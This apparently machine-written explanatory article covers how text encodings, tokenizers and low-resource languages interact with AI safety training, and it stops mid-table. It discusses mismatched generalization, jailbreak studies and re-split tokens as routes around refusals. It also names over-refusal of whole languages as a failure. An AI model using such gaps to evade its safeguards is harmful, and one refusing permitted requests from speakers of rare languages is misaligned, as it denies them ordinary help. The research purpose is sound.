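# AI safety training on corrupted encodings, mixed scripts and low-resource languages

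## Text encodings, tokenizers and safety training

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text, mostly scraped from web pages. Developers then give them a much smaller amount of safety training, which teaches them to decline or redirect harmful requests. The scraped text includes words garbled by software errors, messages that mix two languages, and low-resource languages, which have little usable text (some studies set the cutoff at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). Safety training, by contrast, uses mostly clean text in a few large languages, especially English. Only testing can show whether refusals learned on clean English carry over to other kinds of text. The answer matters to people who ordinarily write in low-resource languages or mix languages, and to anyone looking for a way around the refusals.

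### Characters, bytes and mojibake

A computer stores text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that engineers usually write as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF. W3C's *Character Sets and Encodings*, a guide from the main standards body for the web, describes an encoding as the key that maps bytes to characters. A program that uses the wrong encoding displays garbled text.

For decades, many different text encodings were in use. Most of these older, "legacy" encodings gave each character a single byte, which allowed at most 256 characters, so different regions and companies drew up different tables. Windows-1252 served Western European languages, while Russian and Japanese each had several competing encodings. Most legacy encodings shared ASCII, the first 128 positions, which hold the unaccented Latin letters, the digits and basic punctuation.

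Unicode replaced this arrangement with two separate steps. The first gives every character a number, its code point, in one worldwide catalogue. The Unicode Consortium (2026) released version 18.0 in September, bringing the catalogue to 172,808 characters. The second step turns the code point into bytes, which can be done in several ways. W3C's *What is a character encoding, and why should I care?* gives the example of the Devanagari letter क (ka), whose code point is 915 in hexadecimal. It takes two bytes in UTF-16, three in UTF-8 and four in UTF-32. About 99% of websites now use UTF-8.

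UTF-8, as officially defined in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), encodes each character in one to four bytes, depending on the size of its code point. ASCII characters take one byte. Code points up to 7FF take two, which covers accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic. Those up to FFFF take three, including the main scripts of India and most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The rest take four. For example, the code point of क is 0000 1001 0001 0101 in binary. UTF-8 splits these sixteen digits into groups of four, six and six and puts fixed marker bits in front of each group, which gives the three bytes E0 A4 95.

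If a program reads those three bytes as Windows-1252, it decodes E0 as "à", A4 as "¤" and 95 as "•", so the reader sees three characters instead of one letter. Such garbled text is known by its Japanese name, mojibake. If the program then saves those characters as UTF-8, they take two, two and three bytes, so a letter that took three bytes now takes seven. Repeating the mistake brings the total to fifteen.

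| Stage | Text on screen | Bytes when saved as UTF-8 | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | क | E0 A4 95 | 3 |
| One misreading | क | C3 A0 C2 A4 E2 80 A2 | 7 |
| Two misreadings | Ã ¤• | C3 83 C2 A0 C3 82 C2 A4 C3 A2 E2 82 AC C2 A2 | 15 |

The saved file is valid UTF-8, so a check for invalid bytes will pass it. Nearly all websites use UTF-8, but this does not guarantee that their text is uncorrupted.

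The damage also varies widely between languages. English is almost unaffected because its letters are ASCII, which nearly every encoding represents the same way, so errors are limited to the occasional curly quotation mark or dash. A German sentence stays readable without its umlauts, but a Hindi sentence loses every letter. Other faults affect only one language. For example, the Zawgyi font for Burmese assigned its own meanings to some code points.

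Some mojibake is reversible. Reversing the decoding steps turns "क" back into क, because each original byte survives as some character. But Windows-1252 leaves five byte values unassigned, and one of them, 8D, is the last byte of the Devanagari virama, a very common sign that joins consonants. Some programs pass that byte through as an invisible control code. Others write the replacement character "�", which permanently loses the original byte. "Corrupted text" therefore ranges from mechanical substitutions that a model could in principle learn to undo to text with part of its content missing.

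### How tokenizers split text

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbers rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding, a compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data.

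The tokenizer's own training starts from single characters, plus a mark for the end of a word. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word mark, since two words end that way. The next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds "er" at the end of a word. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Lower*, which is not in the dictionary, becomes "low" and "er".

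With the same four merges, the tokenizer can still build the ending "er" in the misspelling *lwoer*, but "l" and "o" are no longer next to each other, so it cannot form "lo" or "low". It produces four tokens, "l", "w", "o" and "er", instead of the two it produces for the correct spelling. Splitting a word into many small tokens is called fragmentation.

Many modern tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any input. They then merge frequent byte sequences into single tokens. A script with a small share of the tokenizer's training text gets few merges and stays close to one token per byte. Without any merges, a three-byte character takes three tokens, and its mojibake form can take seven.

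*Tokka-Bench* (2026) compared seven tokenizers and measured their fertility, the average number of tokens per word. With the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, English needs 1.3 tokens per word, French 1.5 and German 1.7. Czech and Polish range from 2.2 to 3.7. The highest figure, 7.5 for Hindi, comes from the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and should not be taken as typical of current systems. Text in an unfamiliar script does not always split into many tokens. Google's Gemma 3 needs only 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or almost three characters per token on average.

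Scarce data is one cause of fragmentation, and the rule that splits text before any merging can be another. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Adding Nepali training text, the usual remedy, did not change the figure, and neither did a second increase. The cause was a widely used splitting rule, inherited from GPT-2, that cuts text into runs of Unicode letters. Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule separates them from the letters around them, and merges cannot cross a cut. The word नेपाली ("Nepali") alternates three letters with three vowel signs, so it takes at least six tokens however much training text is added. GPT-4o's tokenizer already has a rule that accepts marks inside words, so the problem affects only some models.

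The evidence that more fragmentation means worse understanding is mixed, so a token count is a poor substitute for a direct test of comprehension. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, scored models on how well they predicted text. Across the 31 languages in the models' training data, higher fertility went with slightly worse prediction. When the score also included languages outside the training data, a tokenizer trained on only six large languages did slightly better than one trained on a balanced mixture of thirty. The paper's explanation is that the smaller mixture's tokenizer breaks text in an unfamiliar language into short byte-level fragments, over which the model's predictions are uncertain but well calibrated. A broader vocabulary produces longer and rarer tokens, which the model treats as if they belonged to the trained languages they resemble.

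A tokenizer normally splits a given string in only one way, called the canonical tokenization, although its vocabulary usually allows others. For example, *lower* could also be split into "l", "o", "w" and "er". This sequence displays as the same word, but it rarely or never appeared in the model's training.

### Safety training and the rates that measure it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This objective treats clean and damaged text the same way. If mojibake or romanized Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters) occurs often enough in the training data, the model gets better at predicting it. The objective also doesn't distinguish helpful text from harmful text, so a later stage has to train the model to do so.

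*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, identifies the main methods of safety training. In safety fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, a model that follows written principles does much of the comparing. In red teaming, testers search for prompts that elicit harmful answers, and developers use the findings for further training. All these methods need examples, annotators or testers in the language concerned. The review reports that most of them were developed in English and depend on large annotated datasets that most languages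 lack.

The behavior that researchers most often test is refusal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted responses to harmful prompts into three classes: the model refuses, the model gives an on-topic answer, or the outcome is unclear because the model misunderstood the prompt or wandered off the subject. The last class is small for a capable model in English and can be very large for a weak model in a rare language. Three rates keep the possibilities apart:

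- The **refusal rate** is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines.
- The **harmful response rate** is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers with harmful content.
- The **comprehension rate** is the share of responses showing that the model understood the prompt.

Many papers instead report an "attack success rate", and some of them count every response that is not a refusal as a success. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in a low-resource language, refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 20 and responds to the other 40 with irrelevant text. Counting non-refusals gives a success rate of 60%, while the harmful response rate is 20%. If the model shows understanding in all 20 harmful answers and in 30 of the refusals, the comprehension rate is 50%, and the harmful share of the prompts it understood is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The 60% rate overstates harm because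 it includes irrelevant text, and the 20% rate understates how often the model fails to refuse requests it understands.

Refusals need the same care, because ten of the 40 in this example show no sign of understanding and may be stock reactions to text the model could not read. A model that refused every message in Hausa would have a harmful response rate of zero but would be useless to Hausa speakers, so a sound test also includes harmless prompts and counts how many the model refuses, which is called over-refusal. Grading is also a weak point, because most studies use a judge model (a language model or classifier that grades the responses), which may have the same trouble with a rare language as the model being tested.

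### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict within a single request between following instructions and staying safe. The second, mismatched generalization, applies directly to unusual text. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied collection of data than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered. An input may then fall outside the range of the safety data but well inside the range of the pretraining data. The model can process the request and follows it, without the refusal it learned in safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as overfitting, because safety training uses relatively little data and tends to fit the particular patterns in it.

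The 2023 experiments changed the form of requests that developers had already treated as harmful. One set had 32 prompts adapted from red-teaming work by OpenAI and Anthropic. A second had 317 prompts, filtered so that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer any of them as written. This design is useful for measuring generalization because a gap in the list of forbidden subjects cannot explain an answer to the altered version. The strongest alterations got on-topic answers to more than 96% of the prompts.

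That percentage does not measure the size of the mismatch, because the attacks behind it drew on both failure modes. The models also date from the spring of 2023. The explanation is partly an inference, since Wei and colleagues had no access to either company's safety data and could only argue that it was unlikely to contain strange inputs. They noted developers' claims that safety training generalizes across languages, but took their own results as a reason for caution. The main disagreement is over how far it generalizes. If a model represents a Zulu sentence and its English translation in much the same way internally, a refusal learned in English may need no Zulu examples, but it will not transfer if it depends on surface features of the English training prompts.

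Under mismatched generalization, the harmful response rate should be highest on inputs that a model understands reasonably well but that safety training covered thinly. The rate should fall again on inputs the model barely understands, because it cannot give a useful answer to a request it cannot read. A low rate in a very rare language is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the rate could rise as the model becomes more capable. Wei and colleagues similarly argued that larger models may widen the mismatch unless developers extend safety training to match, and they called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

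### Hidden shift

A failure confined to unusual text can escape notice for a simple arithmetical reason. The overall harmful response rate is a weighted average of the rates for each group of inputs. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of the traffic and has a harmful response rate *r*, the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

with shares that add up to one. Let 99% of harmful prompts arrive in clean, well-covered text, with a harmful response rate of 1%, and let the remaining 1% arrive in some poorly covered form, with a rate of 40%. The overall rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.99% + 0.40% = 1.39%. A developer who sees only this figure has no means of telling it from a uniform rate of 1.39% everywhere. Yet the small group, with one prompt in a hundred, accounts for nearly three in ten of the harmful responses.

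Such a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a behavior and the inputs the model receives in use is a hidden shift when average scores do not reveal it. Improving the average can hide it further. Halving the rate for clean text to 0.5% would lower the overall rate to about 0.9% without changing the rate for the weak group. Random sampling helps little because a test of 1,000 prompts drawn in proportion to traffic would contain about ten from the weak group, too few for a reliable estimate.

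The average also assumes that each group's share of traffic stays fixed. For people who write in a low-resource language every day, the relevant rate is 40%. Someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the form of the request, so protection against them is only as strong as it is for the worst-protected group, regardless of traffic shares. The only remedy is to report each group separately, which requires someone to have defined the groups first.

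### Three links in the argument

The case for concern about corrupted encodings, mixed scripts and low-resource languages depends on three claims. The first is that such text is common in training data, which corpus audits can check. If it were rare, models would have had little chance to learn it. The second is that models understand it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It found that three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters could keep much of their accuracy on text split into tokens in unusual ways, though the losses varied widely between models. The third is that safety behavior fails more often on such text than on clean text with the same meaning.

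Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. An audit may find a lot of mojibake in a dataset, but later users may filter it out before training. A model may read romanized Hindi fluently and refuse harmful requests in it as reliably as in English. The claims also have to hold for the same kind of text and the same model. Frequent encoding errors in scraped Nepali, good comprehension of misspelled English and weak refusals in Zulu would not together establish that any one model is unsafe on any one kind of input.

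## Audits of scraped text in low-resource languages

Researchers audit a training dataset by reading a small sample of it. Their audits bear on the first of the three claims, that damaged and mixed text is common in training data. Researchers have found a great deal of unusable text in low-resource languages, but they group encoding errors with other faults, so the share of text with encoding damage remains unknown.

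### The 2021 audit of five datasets

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited 205 corpora, each one language's part of one of five larger datasets. Two of the datasets, mC4 and OSCAR, contain ordinary text for training language models. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain pairs of sentences that should be translations of each other, nearly all with English on one side. Fifty-one volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, read about 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer.

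The volunteers sorted the lines into four categories: correct, incorrect translation, wrong language and "not language", which covered codes, isolated names and garbled characters. A correct line was in the right language and, in a translation dataset, had roughly the right meaning. It could be a full sentence, a short phrase or boilerplate (formulaic text of little use for training). For languages that none of them knew, the volunteers relied on dictionaries and web searches. They were also told to be lenient, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to a neutral estimate.

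Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87 samples. Seven of the fifteen came from OSCAR corpora of 1 to 86 lines, too few to influence a model, but others came from large corpora. CCAligned's corpus of English and romanized Arabic had 5.6 million sentence pairs, and the raters classed 96% of its sample as not language and the rest as the wrong language.

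Kreutzer and colleagues use encoding damage mainly as an example. To show what "not language" meant, they printed a line from the Central Kurdish part of CCAligned in which the supposed translation of "organic peanut butter" is a row of replacement characters ("�"). Raters judged 4% of the Central Kurdish sample correct and 48% not language, but the paper doesn't report how many lines failed in this way.

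Romanized corpora were especially poor in quality. The sample of Urdu in its usual script was entirely correct, while the romanized Urdu sample from the same dataset was 0.5% correct and the romanized Hindi sample 1%. The "romanized Japanese" in mC4 included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. A dataset could therefore list a romanized language but contain too little of it for a model to learn.

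These failures barely show in an average over all the text. For each dataset, Kreutzer and colleagues calculated one average that weights every audited language equally and another that weights each language by its number of sentences.

| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct, languages weighted equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.25% | 53.52% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.14% | 83.00% |
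| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.74% | 50.58% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.21% | 98.72% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.40% | 92.66% |

English supplies 36% of the sentences in mC4, and the eight largest languages, all nearly free of errors, together supply more than 63%. The average error rate therefore hides failures in languages with few sentences, just as an average harmful response rate hides failures in small groups. Developers had mostly tested these datasets by training translation systems for large languages, so they had little chance to notice the errors in smaller ones.

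The individual figures are rough, because in a sample of 100 lines an estimate of 50% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, and a corpus with no correct line in the sample could still be about 3% correct. The team mainly chose the smallest corpora and languages for which it had speakers, rather than a random sample, so the equal-weight averages describe only the audited languages. Only one person rated each line. When speakers and non-speakers rated the same CCAligned lines, they agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. These limits don't change the conclusion about the worst corpora, where 90 or more lines in 100 were useless.

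### How cleaning works

Dataset builders have since added steps to their cleaning pipelines. A program first extracts the main text of each web page and discards menus and similar material. A classifier identifies the language, and further steps remove duplicates, repair encodings and filter out documents that appear to be low quality.

Language identification is less reliable for small languages, partly because large languages outnumber them so heavily. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages in Spanish and a thousand in Asturian, a close relative from northern Spain. The classifier recognizes every Asturian page but mislabels a thousand of the Spanish ones (0.1%) as Asturian. Half of the "Asturian" corpus is then Spanish, even though the classifier is right 99.9% of the time.

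Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that text from a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a corpus scraped for a low-resource language. Their pipeline sets a separate confidence threshold for each language and requires every document to contain at least two of the language's most common words. For each of about 1,900 languages, the team also listed words that are frequent in that language and rare in others. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. The team removed those documents unless the web address indicated the right language.

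Language classifiers can also attach a confident label to text unlike anything in their training data, such as an unknown script or gibberish. The usual classifiers look at short sequences of characters and, to save memory, store what they have learned in a fixed number of slots. A sequence that was not in the training data still falls into some slot, often one that belongs to a known language. In *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) added labels for such input to their classifier, GlotLID. They trained 157 of these on random strings in scripts for which they had no real text. Three more cover six kinds of noise, including Latin mojibake, Arabic mojibake, runs of replacement characters and badly converted PDFs. FineWeb2 also uses GlotLID, so text recognized as noise no longer ends up in some small language's corpus.

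Stricter filtering removes good text as well as bad. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger classifier over the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall, the share of good text kept, fell by 77.5%. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the correct share rose from 8% to 80%, but the classifier also removed half of the correct sentences, which is usually too great a loss for a language with little text.

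Encoding repair, by contrast, changes text instead of discarding it. It was the only change that Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) made to the wording of documents in HPLT v2, the corpus they describe in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. Repair works when the damage follows a known rule. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, deleted stray spaces in front of virama signs in South and Southeast Asian scripts. Burmese still looked wrong because of the Zawgyi font, so the team converted every document that a detector judged more likely than not to use it.

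*Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a related fault in Tajik, which uses a Cyrillic alphabet with six additional letters. Some web text comes from legacy fonts that placed the Tajik letters on the code points of other Cyrillic letters, so the same word has several spellings. The model's developers mapped the known substitutions back to the correct letters, then dropped any document in which more than 1% of the Cyrillic characters belonged to neither the Tajik nor the Russian alphabet. Such rules cannot recover the original character from a replacement character, and nobody can write one for a fault that has gone unnoticed, which is more likely in a script that few dataset builders can read.

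Cleaning also removes otherwise ordinary text that mixes languages. In GlotCC, a document fails if at least 60% of its lines do not match its overall language label, or if at least 10% of its characters belong to the wrong script. Kargaran and colleagues treat such mismatches as signs of noise and acknowledge that this makes their corpus more monolingual. Kudugunta and colleagues left romanized Hindi, among other languages, out of MADLAD-400. People still write in these ways, so a model trained only on cleaned corpora would get less mixed-language and romanized text in training than from its users.

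### What later audits found

Several teams now audit their own corpora before releasing them. For MADLAD-400, two of the researchers looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They left out languages whose text was mostly noise or that had 20 documents or fewer, and the final dataset covers 419 languages. Cleaning cut the collection from 5 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion. It removed a much larger share of the text in the less well-resourced half of the languages, where the noisy version was typically four times as large as the clean one.

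Kargaran and colleagues checked up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. On average, 93% of the text was in the right language, and for the median language all of it was. This is far better than the 2021 results, but the test was also easier. For languages they did not know, the auditors relied on clues such as the web address or a country's flag on the page. They also made general comments on quality, but the percentages measure only whether the text was in the right language.

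For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. In 16 of the languages, the 95% confidence interval for the share of documents in the wrong language has an upper limit of 3% or less. The shares are by far the highest for Bosnian and Asturian, which are easily confused with larger related languages. Between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, as were 19% to 31% of the Asturian documents, often Spanish. For Yoruba, a West African language and one of the few low-resource languages reviewed, the interval is 4% to 11%.

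Some of these errors matter more than others. Bosnian and Serbian are mutually intelligible, so a model would still learn usable Bosnian from Serbian text mislabeled as Bosnian. But Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the mC4 text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. A model trained on that text would have learned much less Shona than the size of the corpus suggests.

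Some faults are no worse in small languages. Between 29% and 43% of the English documents in HPLT 3.0 contained leftovers such as menu items and cut-off sentences, compared with 7% to 16% of the Yoruba documents. In very small languages, the more typical problem is a narrow range of subjects. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This text is mostly clean and in the right language, but it contains few of the questions and requests people send to a chatbot.

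*Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, cites a 2021 finding that only 12% of the Lombard translations in WikiMatrix were usable. An independent audit in 2024 sampled WikiMatrix, OSCAR and CCAligned and found that a similar share of the Lombard data, 12.8%, was correct.

### Machine-translated and machine-generated text

Text written by machines is harder to count than text in the wrong language, because it can be fluent. Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate its share and named this as an important gap. Burchell and colleagues remove pages whose HTML contains signs of automatic translation, but this misses translated pages without such signs. In HPLT 3.0, the readers marked text as "unnatural" if it was a list of search keywords, mostly boilerplate or very obviously machine-translated. HPLT 3.0 reports that 24% to 30% of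 the Czech text was unnatural, but one Czech reader marked 34% of the documents and another only 1%, so the figure depends heavily on the reader.

Large amounts of machine-generated text can pass a modern pipeline, as a recent audit of Slovak web text shows. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to look for systematic faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. A native speaker then judged samples of what the agent found without knowing where they came from. The largest find was a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting sites. It made up 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, and 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the documents. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from the network (74%) defective, compared with 8% in a random sample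 of the corpus.

The agent also reported a group of sites as machine-translated, but the speaker found only one defective page in 14. The labels covered wrong language and junk, not how the text was written, so a readable machine translation would have passed. Slovak has about five million speakers and a well-established web presence. Nobody has looked as closely at most of the smaller languages in FineWeb2, where a single network of this kind could contain more text than all the genuine sources combined.

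### The share of encoding damage

None of these audits measured how much text has encoding damage. Kudugunta and colleagues came closest when they noted significant virama problems in 8 of their 498 languages, but that count is of languages rather than text and covers only one type of fault. They also state that a large fraction of the web's text in the Burmese script is in Zawgyi, without giving a percentage. GlotLID has labels for mojibake and replacement characters, but Kargaran and colleagues do not report how often the classifier used them. The readers who checked HPLT 3.0 had no category for encoding errors.

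The 2021 audit gives a rough upper limit on the share of wholly garbled text, since such lines would count as "not language". In mC4, that category made up 11.4% of lines with languages weighted equally and 5.0% with languages weighted by size. In OSCAR, the figures were 6.5% and 0.75%. Wholly garbled lines must be rarer than this, because the category also includes codes, names and other non-language text. The limit does not apply to lightly damaged text, because a lenient reader would probably accept a sentence with a few wrong characters as correct, and a reader who does not know the language might not see the error at all.

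The known cases show that encoding damage exists in several scripts and was once widespread in at least one, but not that it is common in current training data, where builders repair the known faults and GlotLID screens out some of the others. Builders whose pipelines repair encodings could partly measure how common the damage is, with little extra work, by counting the documents the repairs change.

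### Languages covered by safety research

Training data now covers many more languages than safety research does. MADLAD-400, for example, has training text in 419 languages. Lemofouet and colleagues, who selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records, list the main multilingual safety benchmarks. XSafety has 28,000 test items in 10 languages, LinguaSafe covers 12 languages, and ML-Bench covers 14. PolygloToxicityPrompts, which tests for toxic language, has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Datasets for training safety filters cover a similar number of languages. CultureGuard has 386,000 samples in nine languages, and SEALSBench has 266,000 prompts in nine languages used in Southeast Asia.

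African languages have fewer benchmarks than languages from other regions, according to the review. It also cites an earlier survey by Yong and colleagues (2025), which covered nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between languages in safety research was growing.

The number of languages still overstates the coverage. Some benchmarks consist of prompts translated from English, which Lemofouet and colleagues consider a poor guide to the harms that matter locally. Researchers would also have to scan the prompts to learn whether they are in clean standard spelling or in the form people actually type, because the name of a language doesn't indicate this. The review's search may have missed relevant work, because its main keywords include code-switching but not romanization or encoding errors, and a language model did part of the screening.

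### Why audits cannot establish a cause

Finding dirty text in a language's corpus does not show that it makes models unsafe in that language. The closest evidence in these audits concerns translation. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the performance of a translation model in 21 languages with the quality of its training data, which included WikiMatrix and CCAligned. Languages with a higher share of correct lines tended to have better translations, with a rank correlation of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings). Translation performance correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66), and most strongly with the amount of data multiplied by the share of correct lines (0.73), which is roughly the amount of good text.

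Smaller corpora tend to be dirtier, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of quality and quantity, even for translation. Refusals are harder still to interpret, because the languages with the worst web text are largely the ones with the least safety data. If a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Wolof, the cause could be poor pretraining text, missing safety training or both.

It is uncertain whether dirty text makes a model respond harmfully more or less often. It could reduce harmful responses by weakening the model's grasp of the language, or increase them by teaching the model to read garbled requests that its safety training never covered. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice, on clean and damaged versions of the same text, give both models identical safety training, and compare how often each refuses.

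## Tests of whether models understand damaged or unusually split text

A safety test on damaged text is hard to interpret without a separate measure of comprehension. To measure comprehension, researchers alter the text of harmless questions with known answers and compare a model's accuracy on the clean and altered versions. Some papers report the loss in percentage points and others as a share of the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% may be reported as 20 points or as 25%. Either figure can understate the loss of comprehension on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will still get about 25% right.

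### Re-split text in English

The mildest alteration leaves every character in place and changes only the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* tested this on 20 English benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. Models received the text either with its canonical tokens randomly split into smaller valid ones or as single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4% of its usual score with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

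Raw accuracy understates the damage in the weakest results because models can get some answers right by guessing. With random splits, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. The model kept 57% of its score but only 39% of its margin over guessing. Unusual splits helped on a few tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were split into groups of three from the right, as with commas.

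All three models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests. Base models, which have only been pretrained, replied to the same kind of input with garbled text such as "haviin gauests". Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the base model still understood the words. Asked to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model a misspelled word and a correctly spelled but unusually split one, and asked which contained the mistake. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

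Both models therefore seem to recognize the word but treat the odd split as a misspelling. A base model continues a text in the same style, including the apparent mistakes, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in clean prose however the question looks. To find out which part of the tuning matters, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and measured the share of words in its replies that were common English words. The share was 79% with normal tuning but only 7% when the training examples lacked the markers that separate a question from its answer. It was 18% when the researchers kept the markers but replaced each question with the opening of its answer, so the markers alone were not enough.

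A garbled reply is poor evidence that a model failed to understand the text, so comprehension rates based on replies can be too low, especially for models with little instruction tuning.

### Re-split text in 27 languages

English is a favorable case, because most tokenizers and models have seen more of it than of any other language. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar test in 27 languages on six tasks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Splitting the text into single characters raised these losses to 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

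Re-splitting usually makes the input longer, which could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this on translated science questions by using only splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Moving a few token boundaries still lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, though accuracy in English barely changed (88.0% to 87.9%).

It is less clear why languages differ. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute much of the variation to fragmentation, but their published regressions compare questions only within each language. In English and Chinese, questions that the tokenizer already broke into many pieces were more likely to fail after re-splitting, but this relationship was close to zero in Basque and Italian. Scarcity of training text does not fully explain the differences either, since Gemma-3-12B lost a great deal of accuracy on finely split Dutch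 and Swedish, which are not low-resource languages.

The main analysis leaves out nine languages, among them Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Nepali, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. A small loss of accuracy in these languages can be misleading. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the science questions in Telugu fell only from 42.7% to 41.0% with random splits, but it was already poor without them. Gemma's tokenizer uses longer pieces for Telugu, yet Gemma-3-12B scored only 44.8% on the ordinary text. Better tokens alone would probably not fix a model's weak knowledge of a language.

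Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B on English questions split in many different ways. With the best method, its average accuracy across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normally split text. The relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6%, so the training did not make the model less sensitive to splitting.

People who type a message into a chatbot do not choose how it is split into tokens, so few of them will cause an unusual split. Unusual splits can arise when developers change a tokenizer after training, and researchers have also used them to get past refusals. They are useful in these tests mainly because they separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of missing or wrong characters.

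### How the tokenizer changes the effect of damage

Released models differ in size, training data and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the tokenizer. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenizers, which came from existing models. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The team wrote 40 easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Native speakers translated the questions and altered them in ways that occur in real use.

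The table gives the average loss across the 14 models as a percentage of the clean score. A dash marks a combination that the benchmark does not report separately.

| Change to the question | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same meaning | 8 | – | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Code-switching | – | 3 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 11 | – | – | – | – |
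| Typos | 15 | 23 | 17 | – | – |
| Scanning errors | 16 | – | – | – | 24 |
| Neighboring key pressed by mistake | 18 | 18 | 24 | 26 | 19 |
| Romanization | – | – | – | 55 | 60 |
| Styled letters (circled, double-struck and so on) | 59 | – | – | – | – |

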